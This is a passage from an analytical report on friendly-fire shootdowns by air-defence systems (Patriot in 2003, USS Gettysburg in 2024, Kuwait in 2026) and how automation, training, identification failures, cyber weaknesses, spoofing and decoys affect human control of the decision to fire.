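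In the third case, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on 1 March 2026, during the war with Iran. All six crew members ejected and survived. The American command for the Middle East said "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot the jets down by mistake, and early accounts blamed missiles fired from the ground. The Wall Street Journal then reported that the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter had fired three missiles at them, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026). An Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port shortly before, and a source told the Journal that Kuwaiti forces were already on edge when their radar detected the jets approaching.

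Zougla.gr's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ* notes that the Journal relied on three people familiar with the first findings and that Reuters could not confirm their account. The evidence that friendly fire destroyed the jets is firmer. Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) cites data compiled by the Congressional Research Service that attribute all three losses to it. No final investigation of the shootdowns appears to be public. The Army inquiry described in ABC News' *Army investigation into deadly Kuwait attack stops short of assigning blame* (2026) concerns the Iranian attack on American troops on the same day.

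If a Kuwaiti pilot did fire, he launched three missiles at three friendly aircraft without an automatic engagement system choosing the targets. Each launch needed a human action, but all three probably followed from one mistaken belief about whose aircraft they were. Requiring a person to approve every shot does not add a new check each time if the same person relies on the same information.

All three mistakes happened during fighting or within hours of it, when people had good reason to expect an attack. Like the gunners in the exercises described earlier, they were probably more inclined to call an aircraft hostile. The three cases cannot show whether people make more or fewer such mistakes than automatic systems, because nobody has counted how often crews in similar situations correctly held fire.

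### Training and displays that help

Experiments particularly support training in which people see the machine fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, had engineering students run a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some encountered wrong diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that they could occur. Those who had seen the aid fail later checked its advice more thoroughly, though not always thoroughly enough.

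The Army changed Patriot training in a similar way after 2003. It added incidents like the shootdowns to the course and taught crews how to query the system's identifications. Hawley thinks that accepting the system can be wrong was perhaps the most important change. But the Army did not make the training much longer, and operators still moved to other jobs before mastering this one. Hawley recommends difficult cases that stretch trainees' understanding, and warns that simulators are of limited use because it is hard to train people for the extreme situations in which they most need to intervene. No published comparison shows how much the new training reduced errors.

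Displays can help by making the evidence easier to check. On the *Vincennes*, the crew saw the airliner's altitude as a number and had to compare successive readings to tell whether the plane was climbing. Fogarty's team recommended making altitude available on the ship's large displays. According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, the most effective designs encourage people to check a machine's advice for themselves. Explanations that are too simple, or that take a lot of effort to follow, can increase misplaced trust.

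The luggage experiments support a display that withholds the machine's classification until the operator has made a first judgement. This order protected performance under time pressure, but even the hurried participants had 4.5 seconds for each image. Four fast missiles arriving together would leave an operator about 3 seconds for each. Such a display is therefore better suited to a single aircraft or a slow drone, when the operator may have a minute or more to decide.

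## Two friendly-fire cases: Patriot in 2003 and USS Gettysburg in 2024

Two American cases show how misidentification, trust in equipment and lack of time combine in battle. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The Patriot crews had trusted a computer that showed missiles where there were none. In December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down one American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. The captain had decided to fire after his crew lost track of which aircraft were friendly.

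### A Tornado classified as a missile

Patriot's task in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board, it had no assigned role against aircraft, but batteries could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. If the system reported one, the rules allowed the crew to engage it in self-defence.

The Patriot system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. A returning aircraft can resemble one because both may fly fast and low towards the battery. The crew had less than 10 seconds to decide, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's work on fitting the system to its operators.

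The crew had little reason to doubt the classification. Earlier operational tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify tracks, but developers had not fully corrected the problem and the Army had not covered it in training or procedures. Users still believed that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. Hawley writes that the culture in Patriot units favoured "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question".

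The battery fired and destroyed the aircraft. Neither Hawley nor the Board's public summary states whether an operator approved the shot or the system fired by itself. The Board describes Patriot's operating procedure as "largely automatic", so it is plausible that the system fired by itself. Operator approval may have made little difference, because a crew with a few seconds and no independent information could do little more than accept or reject the label.

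IFF should have prevented the shot, but its Mode 4 was unreliable throughout the war. A track from another radar might also have shown that the "missile" had been flying for much longer than a missile could, but the battery could not count on receiving such a track. The Board found that in some cases even the connection between a battery and its own battalion headquarters was weak. It also warned that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed.

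### A false track and an ambiguous order

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look at each target before a battery could fire. They told the batteries to put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode.

Electromagnetic interference caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, the officer in charge of the engagement at the battalion's command post, wanted the batteries to prepare and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The director either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure.

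The interceptor was a PAC-3, which destroys its target by hitting it and uses its own seeker on the final approach. The seeker searched for the ballistic missile, found the F/A-18 instead and guided the interceptor into it.

In 1987 the crew of the *Coontz* could put a missile on the launcher and wait, because that step was reversible. The Patriot director thought he was giving a similar order. In semi-automatic mode he would have been, because firing required a separate approval, although that approval would have delayed the response to a real missile by some seconds.

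IFF may not have helped, because the crew were judging a false track that did not correspond to a real aircraft. The last safeguard was to abort the interceptor in flight, which required someone to realise within seconds that the track was false. Hawley believes the crew never knew for certain that they were engaging an F/A-18.

### What the inquiries found

From August 2003 to June 2004, the Defense Science Board studied Patriot's performance and called the missile defence "a substantial success". It counted eight of the nine missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable one, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. The missiles were relatively slow and did not break up in flight as the Scuds of 1991 had, but the result still matters when weighing the two errors, because Patriot's automated defence missed no assigned target in the same month that it shot down two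 friendly aircraft.

The Board identified three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents:

- *Identification.* The Board was "puzzled" that nobody had found the will and money to fix Mode 4's known faults.
- *Shared awareness.* Patriot batteries, Aegis ships and AWACS radar aircraft did not combine what they detected into one picture.
- *Patriot's own operation.* Its procedures, displays, software and training did not suit airspace full of friendly aircraft.

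Better identification and shared tracks might have saved the Tornado. They would have helped the F/A-18 less, because no other radar could have shown the director what his order would do. That error falls under the third shortfall, and preventing it required clearer displays, different procedures or better training. The Board recommended repairing the IFF system, giving returning aircraft safe corridors and giving operators more control over the system's major actions.

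Hawley's team carried out a separate assessment for the Army in 2004, reading the inquiry documents, interviewing people at Fort Bliss and watching Patriot crews train. Hawley traces the shootdowns to decisions made years earlier. Designers had automated most of an engagement without working out which tasks this left to the operators or whether people could do them. The Army had also cut crew training after 1991, and its board of inquiry wrote that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

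Hawley had warned of these problems in a 1992 working paper. A technical specialist on the Army's investigation later told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened". This makes his explanation more credible than one thought up afterwards, although people who make a prediction may be quick to see it confirmed. Hawley warned of the kind of error to expect, but he accepts that researchers in his field are poor at predicting when such errors will happen or how many there will be.

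### Tighter authority and its cost

After the second shootdown, the U.S. Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, required its own approval for every shot, even in self-defence. The restriction could help if Air Force controllers knew where friendly aircraft were, but it took time that a battery might not have. As an illustration, a missile flying at 1,200 metres per second would come 24 kilometres closer while the crew waited 20 seconds for approval. In the Tornado case, the crew had less than 10 seconds.

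Hawley writes that the decision in effect took Patriot "out of the fight". No more Iraqi missiles came, so the rule caused no missed engagements. Patriot did not fire again in that campaign, so the absence of further friendly-fire shootdowns is weak evidence that the rule improved identification. The Air Force still held this authority when Hawley wrote in 2017.

The Army also wanted better decisions within Patriot units. According to Hawley, it had come to see the usual arrangement, in which two people in a van conducted an engagement, as "no longer viable". In a 2006 operational test of new Patriot software, the Army added a Fire Coordination Center to the battalion command post. This larger team, modelled on the combat information center, or operations room, of an Aegis cruiser, was meant to have a fuller view of the air situation and take over the decision to fire.

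The unit completed its scheduled training for the test, but individuals and crews did not reach the required performance. During the test, simulated friendly-fire shootdowns and the conditions that lead to them, such as lost tracks and broken network connections, were still "all-too-frequent". The Army's evaluators concluded that the new software required more of operators than the existing training standard prepared them for. These findings were mostly ignored in the request to release the software to units. Because the crews were poorly prepared, the test cannot show how well the new team would have worked with proper training.

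### A cruiser rejoins its strike group

The *Gettysburg* had the kind of operations room that the Army wanted to copy, and its Aegis system was among the most modern in service, according to TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser Was In The Middle Of A Refueling Mission*. The ship was also in charge of air defence for the *Harry S. Truman* carrier strike group. But Navy investigators found that it had operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. It reached the Red Sea three or four days beforehand and took no part in planning the group's first attack on Houthi targets in Yemen.

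The Navy released a heavily redacted version of the investigation on 4 December 2025. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's official summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the incident to too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that sailors did not speak up firmly enough to stop a mistake.

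Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reconstructs the evening in Greenwich time. On 21 December the group launched its strikes at about 17:00. Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions and identities, was down from about 18:00 until just after 21:00. The Houthis responded sooner than expected with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* cites an American official as saying that the group shot down two of each.

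Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. The *Gettysburg*'s captain, Justin Hodges, was surprised by the change and called his superiors to raise concerns. As aircraft returned to the carrier, some radio messages went unanswered, and observers on the cruiser came to believe all the friendly jets had landed.

The ship's radar view was also incomplete. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* explains that a helicopter was landing on the cruiser, so the crew had to reduce radar coverage until shortly before the shots. An E-2D Hawkeye radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its own radar.

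Two F/A-18s approaching the carrier therefore appeared on the *Gettysburg* as "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. Between 23:25 and 23:26 the ship fired an SM-2 missile at each. The first jet had been refuelling other aircraft. Its crew assumed the missile was meant for a drone until they saw the missile turn towards them, and they ejected just before it hit. The second crew saw the explosion, then another launch. They accelerated, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them and fell into the sea.

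The cruiser also targeted a third F/A-18, according to Air Force Times. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports only that the ship tracked it. Neither account explains why the crew did not fire at it.

### What the watch did not know

The ship's IFF system had been failing intermittently for weeks. Sometimes it displayed old replies, did not show Mode 5 replies, or failed to match them with data from the network that combines radar tracks from several ships. The sailors on duty that night did not know it was faulty. Link 16 had also become unreliable, and investigators listed a problem with the messages that aircraft use to report their own position and identity. The investigators attributed the mistake partly to "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working.

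That belief made a missing reply seem stronger evidence of an attacker than it was. In the earlier example, only one friend in 50 failed to reply, so silence was 50 times as likely from an attacker as from a friend. If the ship's own equipment then loses half of the replies it should show, about 51% of friends will appear silent, and silence will be only about twice as likely from an attacker.

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gives a more detailed account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He wrote it in early 2025, before the investigation came out, and relied on unnamed sources. According to Eyer, one operator received a correct Mode 5 reply from the jet. The crew then reduced radar coverage for the helicopter, and when the radar detected the jet again, they identified it as a hostile missile. Another operator recognised the jet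 from its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button, and the message got stuck in the computer. Someone on the carrier also announced over the air defence radio circuit that the jet was friendly, but not insistently enough for the cruiser's crew to notice.

Eyer says software faults held up IFF replies, position messages and reports of radar emissions, and that the Navy had not told the ship about these faults. The published findings confirm the IFF and position-message problems, and a senior Navy officer told reporters that the IFF fault also affected other ships. Eyer's claims that an operator had the correct reply and that a report got stuck remain allegations.

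He also describes a safeguard that should have worked whatever other mistakes the crew made. Aegis sends an IFF query before any missile launch and blocks the shot if it receives a valid Mode 5 reply. If he is right, the block had a dangerous default, because a lost reply left the ship free to fire, just as no reply would. Switching Aegis to a more automatic mode would not have helped, because it would have relied on the same query. A safer design would warn the crew if the ship stopped receiving replies from aircraft already known to be friendly.

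### Who authorised the shots

There is good evidence that Captain Hodges authorised the engagement, because the investigators attribute it to his decision. This suggests that people ordered the shots, rather than Aegis firing by itself under the Auto-Special doctrine. The evidence on the exact mode is weaker, because the published accounts do not specify the firing doctrine in force or who pressed which button.

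The strike group's commander, an admiral, could overrule the cruiser's captain. Eyer calls this arrangement "command by negation", meaning that the captain may act unless a superior stops him. The cruiser would hold fire until the captain decided to shoot, but his decision would then stand unless the admiral or the officers watching on his behalf intervened. Oversight from above the ship can therefore work as it does in automatic mode, even when firing requires a human decision on board.

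This veto failed. The group's lawyer noticed at 23:25 that friendly symbols had appeared on what the crew had called a missile, and someone then said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement, the battle watch captain, on duty for the strike group's commander, gave no order to cease fire or break off. TWZ reports that people did call for a ceasefire, but that the cruiser's crew ignored the calls or did not hear them.

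The two shots were about a minute apart. An officer who understood the first warning at once could perhaps have prevented the second shot, but most of the five-minute delay came after that shot. The delay still mattered because the cruiser might have fired at another aircraft. Investigators concluded that the admiral should have stopped the shot at the second jet, according to Task & Purpose. They also wrote that sailors across the group had enough information and time to prevent the incident.

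### Repairs to Aegis and to training

Navy officials say they have since spent more than $55 million to correct deficiencies in Aegis. More than 30 American warships had taken part in sustained combat in the region, and the officials said several software problems had posed risks to crews. They described the IFF correction as part of a wider effort to clear a backlog of such faults, but did not say how much of that money went to fixing the fault behind this shootdown.

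The Navy also started 15 training initiatives. A new Office of Warfighting Advantage is meant to apply lessons from accidents to future training, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG deployment* (2025). The officials gave no test results for the corrected software and no error rates from the new training. Showing that the changes work would require exercises in which links fail, radar coverage drops and friendly aircraft return during a simulated attack.

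### Two kinds of misplaced trust

The main difference between the cases is where the wrong identification came from.

| | Tornado, 2003 | F/A-18, 2003 | Two F/A-18s, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System's report | Anti-radiation missile | Ballistic missile that did not exist | Unknown |
| What the crew did not know | Patriot could confuse an aircraft with a missile | The track was false; the director also missed that readying launchers would fire one | IFF was faulty and friendly jets were still in the air |
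| Human part in the shot | Approved it or did not stop it | Ordered launchers to ready | Captain decided to fire |
| Safeguards that failed | IFF, tracks from other sensors | Launchers on standby, abort in flight | IFF, data link, superior's veto |

In 2003 the Patriot system gave its operators a specific but wrong identification. The *Gettysburg*'s crew in 2024 had too little information from their systems and assumed they were seeing the threat they expected, which makes the case more like the *Vincennes* shootdown than the Patriot cases. The crew had just come under missile attack, and Eyer writes that the ships had orders to destroy anything they could not positively identify as friendly.

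But the *Gettysburg*'s crew, like the Patriot crews, trusted their equipment too much. Breaking Defense reports that investigators criticised sailors up and down the chain of command for this. The ship's display was missing replies from friendly aircraft, whereas the Patriot crews' display showed a missile. After 2003 the Army trained operators to question a machine's positive identifications, but that training alone would not teach them to ask whether a sensor had stopped working.

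The *Gettysburg* had the kind of larger team, with more information, that the Army had hoped would prevent mistakes like those of Patriot's two-person crews. It also had the support of a whole strike group, but the information that could have saved the jets did not reach the captain in a form he acted on. A larger team helps only if someone can quickly combine what its members know and if a junior sailor can interrupt an engagement.

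Moving the authority to fire elsewhere would have had different effects in the two cases. Requiring approval from the carrier might have protected the F/A-18 Super Hornets, because people there had information that the jets were friendly. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had almost no time to ask. The Red Sea group also faced real cruise missiles that night, and the requirement would have applied to firing on those too. Requiring approval would be safest for slow or uncertain contacts near a carrier's landing route, where friendly aircraft are common and a brief check adds little risk.

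### Blame and hindsight

After the F/A-18 shootdown in 2003, an Army board recommended that a general reprimand the tactical director. It held that he had enough evidence to end the engagement after the launch and faulted him for not doing so. Hawley calls this "an obvious example of hindsight bias", the tendency to overestimate how easy a mistake was to see once the outcome is known. He argues that the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

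His case is strong on training but weaker on the abort, because he does not describe the evidence that the board had in mind, and the inquiry reports he drew on were classified. A fair finding against the director would have to show that this evidence reached him while the interceptor was in flight, and that an officer with the same training would have understood it in time.

The same difficulty arises with the finding that Hodges' decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent". The investigators judged it against the "totality of information" available to him, but they also found that he had poor awareness of the situation, that his team could not help him regain it, and that some of the earlier decisions constraining him were beyond his control. An investigator can put together a radio call, an IFF record and a flight plan afterwards, whereas Hodges had to do it during an attack with some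 of the information missing.

Hindsight bias can explain at most part of the finding, because some people, including the strike group's lawyer, recognised the danger at the time. The case for blame is stronger for the second shot than for the first, because warnings had begun before it was fired. Investigators also held that the captain could have understood and reduced the effects of the faulty equipment and the crew's weak skills. This criticism concerns the days before the attack, when he had more time. He could have asked about the recurring IFF failures that his own sailors had seen. If Eyer is right that nobody had disclosed the software defect, the captain could not have asked about it.

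Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who endorsed the investigation, accepted part of the responsibility. He wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" in the strike group, given the state of its equipment and its crews' proficiency. Air Force Times reports that the Navy relieved Hodges of his post in January 2025. Eyer described this as a change of command, not a dismissal, but considered Hodges's career over. The Navy says it took action against everyone involved, but it redacted the names and penalties, so outsiders cannot tell whether senior officers faced any consequences.

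Eyer had warned that the Navy might make one captain a scapegoat and leave larger faults in place. The money spent on Aegis shows that the Navy's response went beyond the captain. The IFF fault was widespread and more than 30 warships had fought in the region, but this is the only publicly known case of one of them shooting down a friendly jet, so the fault alone does not explain the shootdown. The crew's lack of practice with the strike group, the reduced radar coverage and the captain's decision probably combined with the fault to cause it. The fault may also have led to near misses on other ships that never became public.

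## Cyber intrusion, false signals and overload

The *Gettysburg*'s crew mistook friendly jets for missiles, although the published findings show no enemy tampering with their equipment. An attacker can try to cause similar confusion by breaking into a computer, sending false signals or launching more objects than the defence can handle. These methods affect the people supervising the weapon in only a few ways.

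| Effect of the attack | In semi-automatic mode | In automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| The display shows something untrue | The operator may approve a shot at a friend or refuse one at an attacker | The supervisor may veto a correct shot or let a wrong one go |
| The link to the authorising commander fails | No approval arrives, so the system holds fire | The system can still fire, but the commander cannot stop it |
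| False objects appear | The operator loses time and may approve useless shots | The system may fire at them |
| Real attackers stay hidden | The system has no shot to propose | The system does not fire |
| Crew or ammunition run out | Attackers get through while waiting for approval | Attackers get through once the launchers are empty |

Changing the mode does not help against hidden attackers, because neither a person nor a computer can respond to an object that has no track.

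If an attacker has falsified only the display, the weapon's computer still has correct tracks, and an operator who trusts the screen may veto a correct shot. If the tracks themselves are false, the operator and the automatic mode rely on the same bad data, so requiring the operator's approval adds little protection. In both cases, the operator can catch the error only with independent information.

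Missing information is often easier to notice than false information. Jamming that floods a radar with noise usually leaves visible interference on the display, so the crew know they cannot rely on the radar, but a convincing false track gives no such warning. In 2003, even accidental interference caused Patriot to report a missile that did not exist.

### What auditors found in American weapons

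GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), which contains the best-known public findings on cyber weaknesses, reviewed tests on major weapons that the Pentagon was developing. Testers playing the enemy took control of systems relatively easily and operated largely undetected. According to Gidman (2018), in *Audit*, the tests covered five years, and the weaknesses included easily guessed passwords and known faults that nobody had fixed.

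GAO reported that in one test, the team could see the operators' screens and manipulate the system. In another, the testers restarted a system, and its operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal. Operators of an unreliable system can therefore miss an intrusion because they have learned to treat odd behaviour as routine. Even operators who noticed something could not always respond effectively, according to a passage quoted in Journal of Cyber Policy's *Checking In on the GAO Report. Yeah, That One…*.

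Lygaas noted in an article on the review that one weapon did keep out unauthorised remote users, though not insiders. Axios's *Report finds cyber vulnerabilities in U.S. military weapons systems* (2018) reports that GAO also thought the Pentagon knew of only a fraction of the weaknesses, partly because testers had not examined every system. GAO did not publicly name the weapons. Its review is strong evidence that such weaknesses were common in new American weapons, but it does not show that anyone could have taken over a Patriot battery or an Aegis ship.

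A second audit from the same year, the DoD Inspector General's *Security Controls at DoD Facilities for Protecting Ballistic Missile Defense System* (2018), examined how well facilities protected technical information about missile defence on classified networks. Defense Daily lists lapses such as unlocked server racks, known network weaknesses that managers had not dealt with, and access without a second proof of identity. An enemy who stole such information might learn how to build better decoys or jammers. But the auditors did not examine whether an intruder could fire or disable a weapon. They also visited only 5 of 104 sites and did not choose them as a statistical sample, according to Data Center Dynamics, so nobody can calculate from their findings how common the lapses were.

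### Signs of improvement and gaps in testing

In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, judged 6 of 12 weapons and other military systems survivable, 2 partly survivable and 4 not survivable, mainly because of cyber weaknesses. Over the previous nine years, it had judged only 40 of 132 (30%) survivable.

The rise from 30% to 50% may be due to chance. If the true rate were still 30%, a group of 12 systems would include at least 6 survivable ones about 12% of the time. The office also assesses different systems each year, and this group was not limited to air defence.

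The office also supported more than 70 cyber assessments during the year, some of them covering air defence, which gave further evidence of progress. Its "red teams", who play the attacker, found it harder to enter networks and stay there. Stronger defences would explain this, but DOT&E also says the teams need more resources, so a determined state might do better. Commanders were still wary of simulated attacks that could disrupt their training, which also limits how severe the tests can be.

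People were better at noticing attacks when they had prepared. When red teams targeted Navy ships during exercises, the ships reported more cyber incidents than they had before. The testing office credits specialist defenders on board and planned responses given to the ships in advance. More reports do not necessarily mean that crews recovered in time to keep fighting, and the office still found shortcomings in how ships classified and reported incidents.

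An attacker may not need a conventional computer network to carry out a cyberattack. In its annual report for fiscal year 2023, DOT&E wrote that relatively simple cyberattacks carried by radio had caused "critical mission disruptions" that year. It gave no public details of the systems involved. Weapons that depend on radio links and radar therefore need protection at their antennas as well as at their network connections.

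For missile defence, the largest gap is that testers have not rigorously examined the whole network under realistic attack. It joins Aegis, Patriot and other weapons to radars, satellites and a command system. According to DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, a chapter of the same annual report, testers examined individual parts in fiscal year 2025, including a long-range radar and the command system. Plans for larger tests were scaled back because of delays, unavailable equipment and parts that the Missile Defense Agency later judged untestable as configured.

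Testing each part separately can miss failures that spread from one part to another. A secure launcher may still act on a false track from a compromised radar, and a commander may be misled by a display that shows the wrong information even when the radar is secure. Only a test with connected systems and real crews can show whether people notice such errors before the weapon fires.

Tests of jamming, decoys and large attacks have also been limited. In June 2025, a Patriot with new software destroyed a manoeuvring target that carried electronic attack equipment. This shows that the system can work against some interference, but it was a single developmental test, and the Pentagon's testing office did not observe it. There may be less evidence in future. In June 2026, GAO reported that staff cuts had constrained the office's oversight of weapons, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD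 changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The Pentagon had cut nearly 100 civilian posts there.

### Intrusions in tests and in combat

A successful test shows that an intrusion is possible under the conditions of the test. The public evidence that an enemy has done the same in combat is much weaker.

In July 2015, the German trade magazine *Behörden Spiegel* reported that a German Patriot unit in Turkey had carried out unexplained commands, possibly from hackers. The German government denied the report. No technical evidence or later official confirmation appears to be public, so the story should carry almost no weight as a precedent. The tests that GAO reviewed make such an intrusion more plausible in general, but they are not evidence that this one happened.

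The lack of confirmed cases is not strong reassurance either. A government whose air defence had failed in this way would want to keep the failure secret, and so would the attacker, who might want to repeat the attack. A crew might also blame a faulty computer, as the operators in GAO's example did. Outsiders can observe interference with radio signals more easily, because it often affects civilian aircraft as well.

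### Jamming, spoofing and Flight 8243

Satellite navigation receivers calculate their position from faint radio signals. Jamming drowns out these signals, so the receiver loses its position or gives an unreliable one. Spoofing supplies false signals, and the receiver may then report a wrong position as if it were correct. Armed forces use both against drones, but it is hard to keep either from affecting other receivers.

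On 25 December 2024, Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243, an Embraer 190 from Baku, suffered severe damage while approaching Grozny in southern Russia. It crossed the Caspian Sea and crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. Russian officials at first suggested a bird strike. Kazakhstan's preliminary report pointed to metal objects from outside the aircraft, according to Global Voices' *‘Foreign metal objects’ led to the crash of Azerbaijan Airlines flight* (2025).

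A year after the crash, Kazakhstan's Transport Ministry concluded that warhead elements had presumably caused the damage, but it could not establish where the warhead came from, according to OC Media's *Kazakhstan’s interim report finds ‘warhead elements’ caused Azerbaijan Airlines crash*. *Kazakhstan completes AZAL plane expert reviews, finalizing technical findings* (2026), from the Azerbaijani news agency Report, describes a hit by a Russian Pantsir-S and the use of electronic warfare as preliminary findings.

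The strongest public evidence of who fired is President Putin's statement to Azerbaijan's president in October 2025 that Russian air defence missiles had exploded near the airliner. Six months later, the two countries agreed on compensation, according to Report's *Kazakhstan continues probe into AZAL crash near Aktau* (2026). The technical investigation was still open on 1 May 2026. The Astana Times' *AZAL Plane Crash Investigation Near Aktau Enters Final Stage* (2026) reports that experts had by then submitted findings on the navigation equipment, but the commission had not yet published its conclusions.

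Interference could contribute to such a shootdown in several ways. Pilots who lose satellite navigation may drift off their route or stay longer in dangerous airspace while they try to land. Many aircraft also broadcast the position that their navigation equipment calculates, so air defence crews who use those broadcasts may lose sight of the airliner or see it in the wrong place. A defender who jams drones may therefore weaken the evidence that crews use to recognise civilian aircraft.

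None of these links is established for Flight 8243. The published findings describe what happened to the aircraft, but not what the missile crew saw on their display, which mode they were using or whether anyone approved the shot. Interference may have brought the airliner into danger without causing the misidentification, or the crew might have made the same mistake without the interference. Evidence of jamming would not prove spoofing. The missile unit's radar and launch records would help settle these points.

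The case also shows that attackers can cause a false engagement without interfering with the defender's equipment. Putin said the missiles had been aimed at Ukrainian drones. If so, the drones' presence alone made the mistake possible by giving the crew reason to expect an attack while an airliner was in the same airspace.

### Decoys and mass drone raids

An attacker can overload air defences without cyber intrusion or false signals. On 9 July 2025, Russia launched 728 drones and 13 missiles at Ukraine, according to Ukraine's air force. On 7 September, it counted 810 drones and 13 missiles in another raid. Both drone totals include decoys, which are cheap aircraft that carry little or no explosive but that defenders must treat as possible attackers.

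The air force said it had stopped 747 of the 810 drones (92%) and 4 of the 13 missiles (31%) on 7 September. The overall rate of 91% is therefore a poor measure of defence against the missiles, the most dangerous weapons. The figures come from one side in the war. They include drones that defenders jammed as well as those they shot down, and they do not show how many of the drones that got through were decoys.

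When an attack includes decoys, the operator must decide whether an object is worth an interceptor rather than whether it is hostile. Suppose 50 attackers and 50 decoys approach a battery with 60 interceptors, each of which always hits. If the crew cannot tell them apart and fires at 60 of the objects, it will on average stop 30 attackers and let 20 through. If the battery's sensors correctly reject 80% of the decoys and wrongly reject 5% of the attackers, about 58 objects remain. The battery can engage them all, and only two or three attackers get through.

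Better sorting therefore helps greatly, but it creates a new kind of missed engagement, in which the system misclassifies a real attacker as a decoy and holds fire. Sorting also takes some of the crew's limited time. Defenders can reduce this load by dividing the raid between several crews or by using cheap guns and interceptor drones against the slow objects, which saves the expensive missiles for the fast ones.

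There is little independent evidence of how well American systems cope with such raids. DOT&E writes that Patriot "showed some capability" against the missiles Iran fired at Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar in 2025. Ukraine has also used Patriot in combat, but DOT&E has no access to the Army's data on its performance there. DOT&E also still lacks an accredited computer model of Patriot that it could use to examine raids too large or expensive to stage.

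Image recognition can help to separate decoys from attackers, but people can deliberately mislead it. In 2017, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made a toy turtle that a standard image classifier labelled as a rifle from most angles. That same year, researchers at the University of Illinois photographed altered road signs from different distances and angles and found that a classifier still recognised most of them. A military sensor may add infrared images, radar or a series of views during an approach, so a laboratory result against one classifier may not apply to it. Fielded sensors could still be vulnerable, however. DOT&E was still developing methods and red teams to test military AI in fiscal year 2025, and no public trial appears to measure how often such deception works against a fielded air defence sensor.

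### What the system should do when the link fails

An attacker can exploit whatever the system is set to do when it loses contact with the person who authorises shots. If it holds fire, the attacker can disable the defence by jamming or cutting the link. If it begins to fire by itself, jamming or cutting the link removes the human check, and the attacker might time this for when friendly or civilian aircraft are nearby.

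A broken link is usually weak evidence of an attack. Suppose a battery comes under attack in one hour out of every 1,000, and the link fails by accident in about 10 of the other 999. If attackers always cut the link first, it will fail in about 11 of the 1,000 hours, one of which brings an attack. The probability of an attack during a failure is then about 9%, compared with 0.1% in an average hour. That increase justifies alerting the crew and preparing the launchers. But a system that fired at every unidentified aircraft after a failure would endanger friendly traffic in about 10 hours without an attack for each hour with one.

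The default for when the link fails can differ by type of target, much as Patriot crews after 2003 usually engaged ballistic missiles automatically but aircraft manually. The system could keep firing at ballistic missiles, which leave little time to restore the link, and hold fire on aircraft. But an attacker who could falsify tracks might then control how the system classifies a target, and so whether it fires.

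An operator can break a rule that requires approval to fire unless the equipment also enforces it. In Iran's account of Flight 752, the operator lacked permission to fire, but his equipment still allowed him to launch. A system that blocked unapproved launches would have prevented that shot, but it would also have prevented him from defending the area if the target had been a real missile.

*Independent sensors* can expose false or missing tracks, because an attacker has to deceive every sensor consistently. The rule for combining their outputs determines how many attackers the system misses and how many friends it engages. Suppose two sensors each recognise 95% of attackers and wrongly flag 5% of friends, and their errors are independent. If the system fires only when both sensors identify a target as hostile, it engages about 90% of attackers and 0.25% of friends. If it fires when either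 does, it engages 99.75% of attackers but almost 10% of friends. Requiring both also lets an attacker stop the defence by blinding one sensor, unless the crew is allowed to continue with the other.

Sensors lose some of their independence if their data pass through the same computers. The U.S. and Canadian air forces are developing a cloud-based command system that combines information into a single air picture. A shared picture could prevent mistakes like those of 2003, when Patriot batteries worked largely alone. But DOT&E warns that cloud systems in general can concentrate cyber risks from several missions in one place. Keeping a separate radar display or voice circuit as a check requires money and staff, and comparing it with the main picture takes time.

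*Authenticated links* use cryptography to confirm that a message came from someone with the right key and was not changed in transit. They can stop a forged order to fire or cease fire, but they do not prevent jamming, and a wrong order will still pass the check if it comes from a mistaken commander or an intruder who controls a genuine terminal. Units also have to distribute and change the keys. A crew with an outdated key may reject real orders, much as a friendly aircraft with the wrong IFF code fails to identify itself.

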